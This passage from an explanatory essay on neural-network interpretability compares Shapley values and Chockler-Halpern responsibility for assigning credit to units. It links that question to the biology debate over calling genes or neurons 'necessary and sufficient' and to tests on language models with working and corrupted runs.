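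For the standby backup, the Shapley calculation lets B respond, so B gets half the credit for an answer it did not help produce. A's responsibility of 1 depends on freezing B at 0 while A is silent, a state the intact network never enters on a question about France. Chockler and Halpern discuss excluding such unreasonable settings. If we exclude this one, A's responsibility falls to 1/2.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity" and reports an experiment in which responsibility predicted how people assign blame or credit within a group better than simple dependence did. This supports the measure as an account of human judgement, but its more practical use for a network is to show how much damage the network can take before it loses a behaviour. Chockler and Halpern note that if three redundant components each score 1/3, the system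 can lose any two at once and still work.

Both measures take a lot of computation for a large network. Calculating exact Shapley values means computing the margin for every subset of units, which is feasible for Yavuz's twelve neurons but not for a whole layer. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) therefore estimated the values from samples when ranking units in image classifiers. Calculating responsibility means searching for the smallest set of changes, which Chockler and Halpern prove is computationally hard in general.

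### The same dispute in biology

Biologists who disable and activate a gene or neuron often call it "necessary and sufficient" for a trait or behaviour. According to Nature (2018), the phrase appears in some 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that this misuses logic and leads researchers to wrong conclusions. In logic, the phrase means that one thing holds if and only if the other does. *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* explains that the gene *eyeless* is necessary for a retina to develop but not sufficient, because other genes must also be present. According to EASE's *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018), the Yoshiharas would replace the phrase with "indispensable and inducing" in most cases.

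Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, not in its narrow logical sense. This describes the usage fairly, but the shorthand obscures the different settings of those experiments. In a language model, one test uses a working run and the other a corrupted one. Passing both therefore does not show that the answer appears if and only if the unit is active.

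An essay in The Transmitter goes further and recommends using lesions and other disturbances to model the whole process behind a behaviour, instead of labelling its parts "necessary" or "sufficient".

Changing the words would solve only part of the problem. "Inducing" describes well what Yona and colleagues did when they switched on a person's neuron at X. But "indispensable" would be as doubtful as "necessary" for a neuron that they reversed instead of removing.
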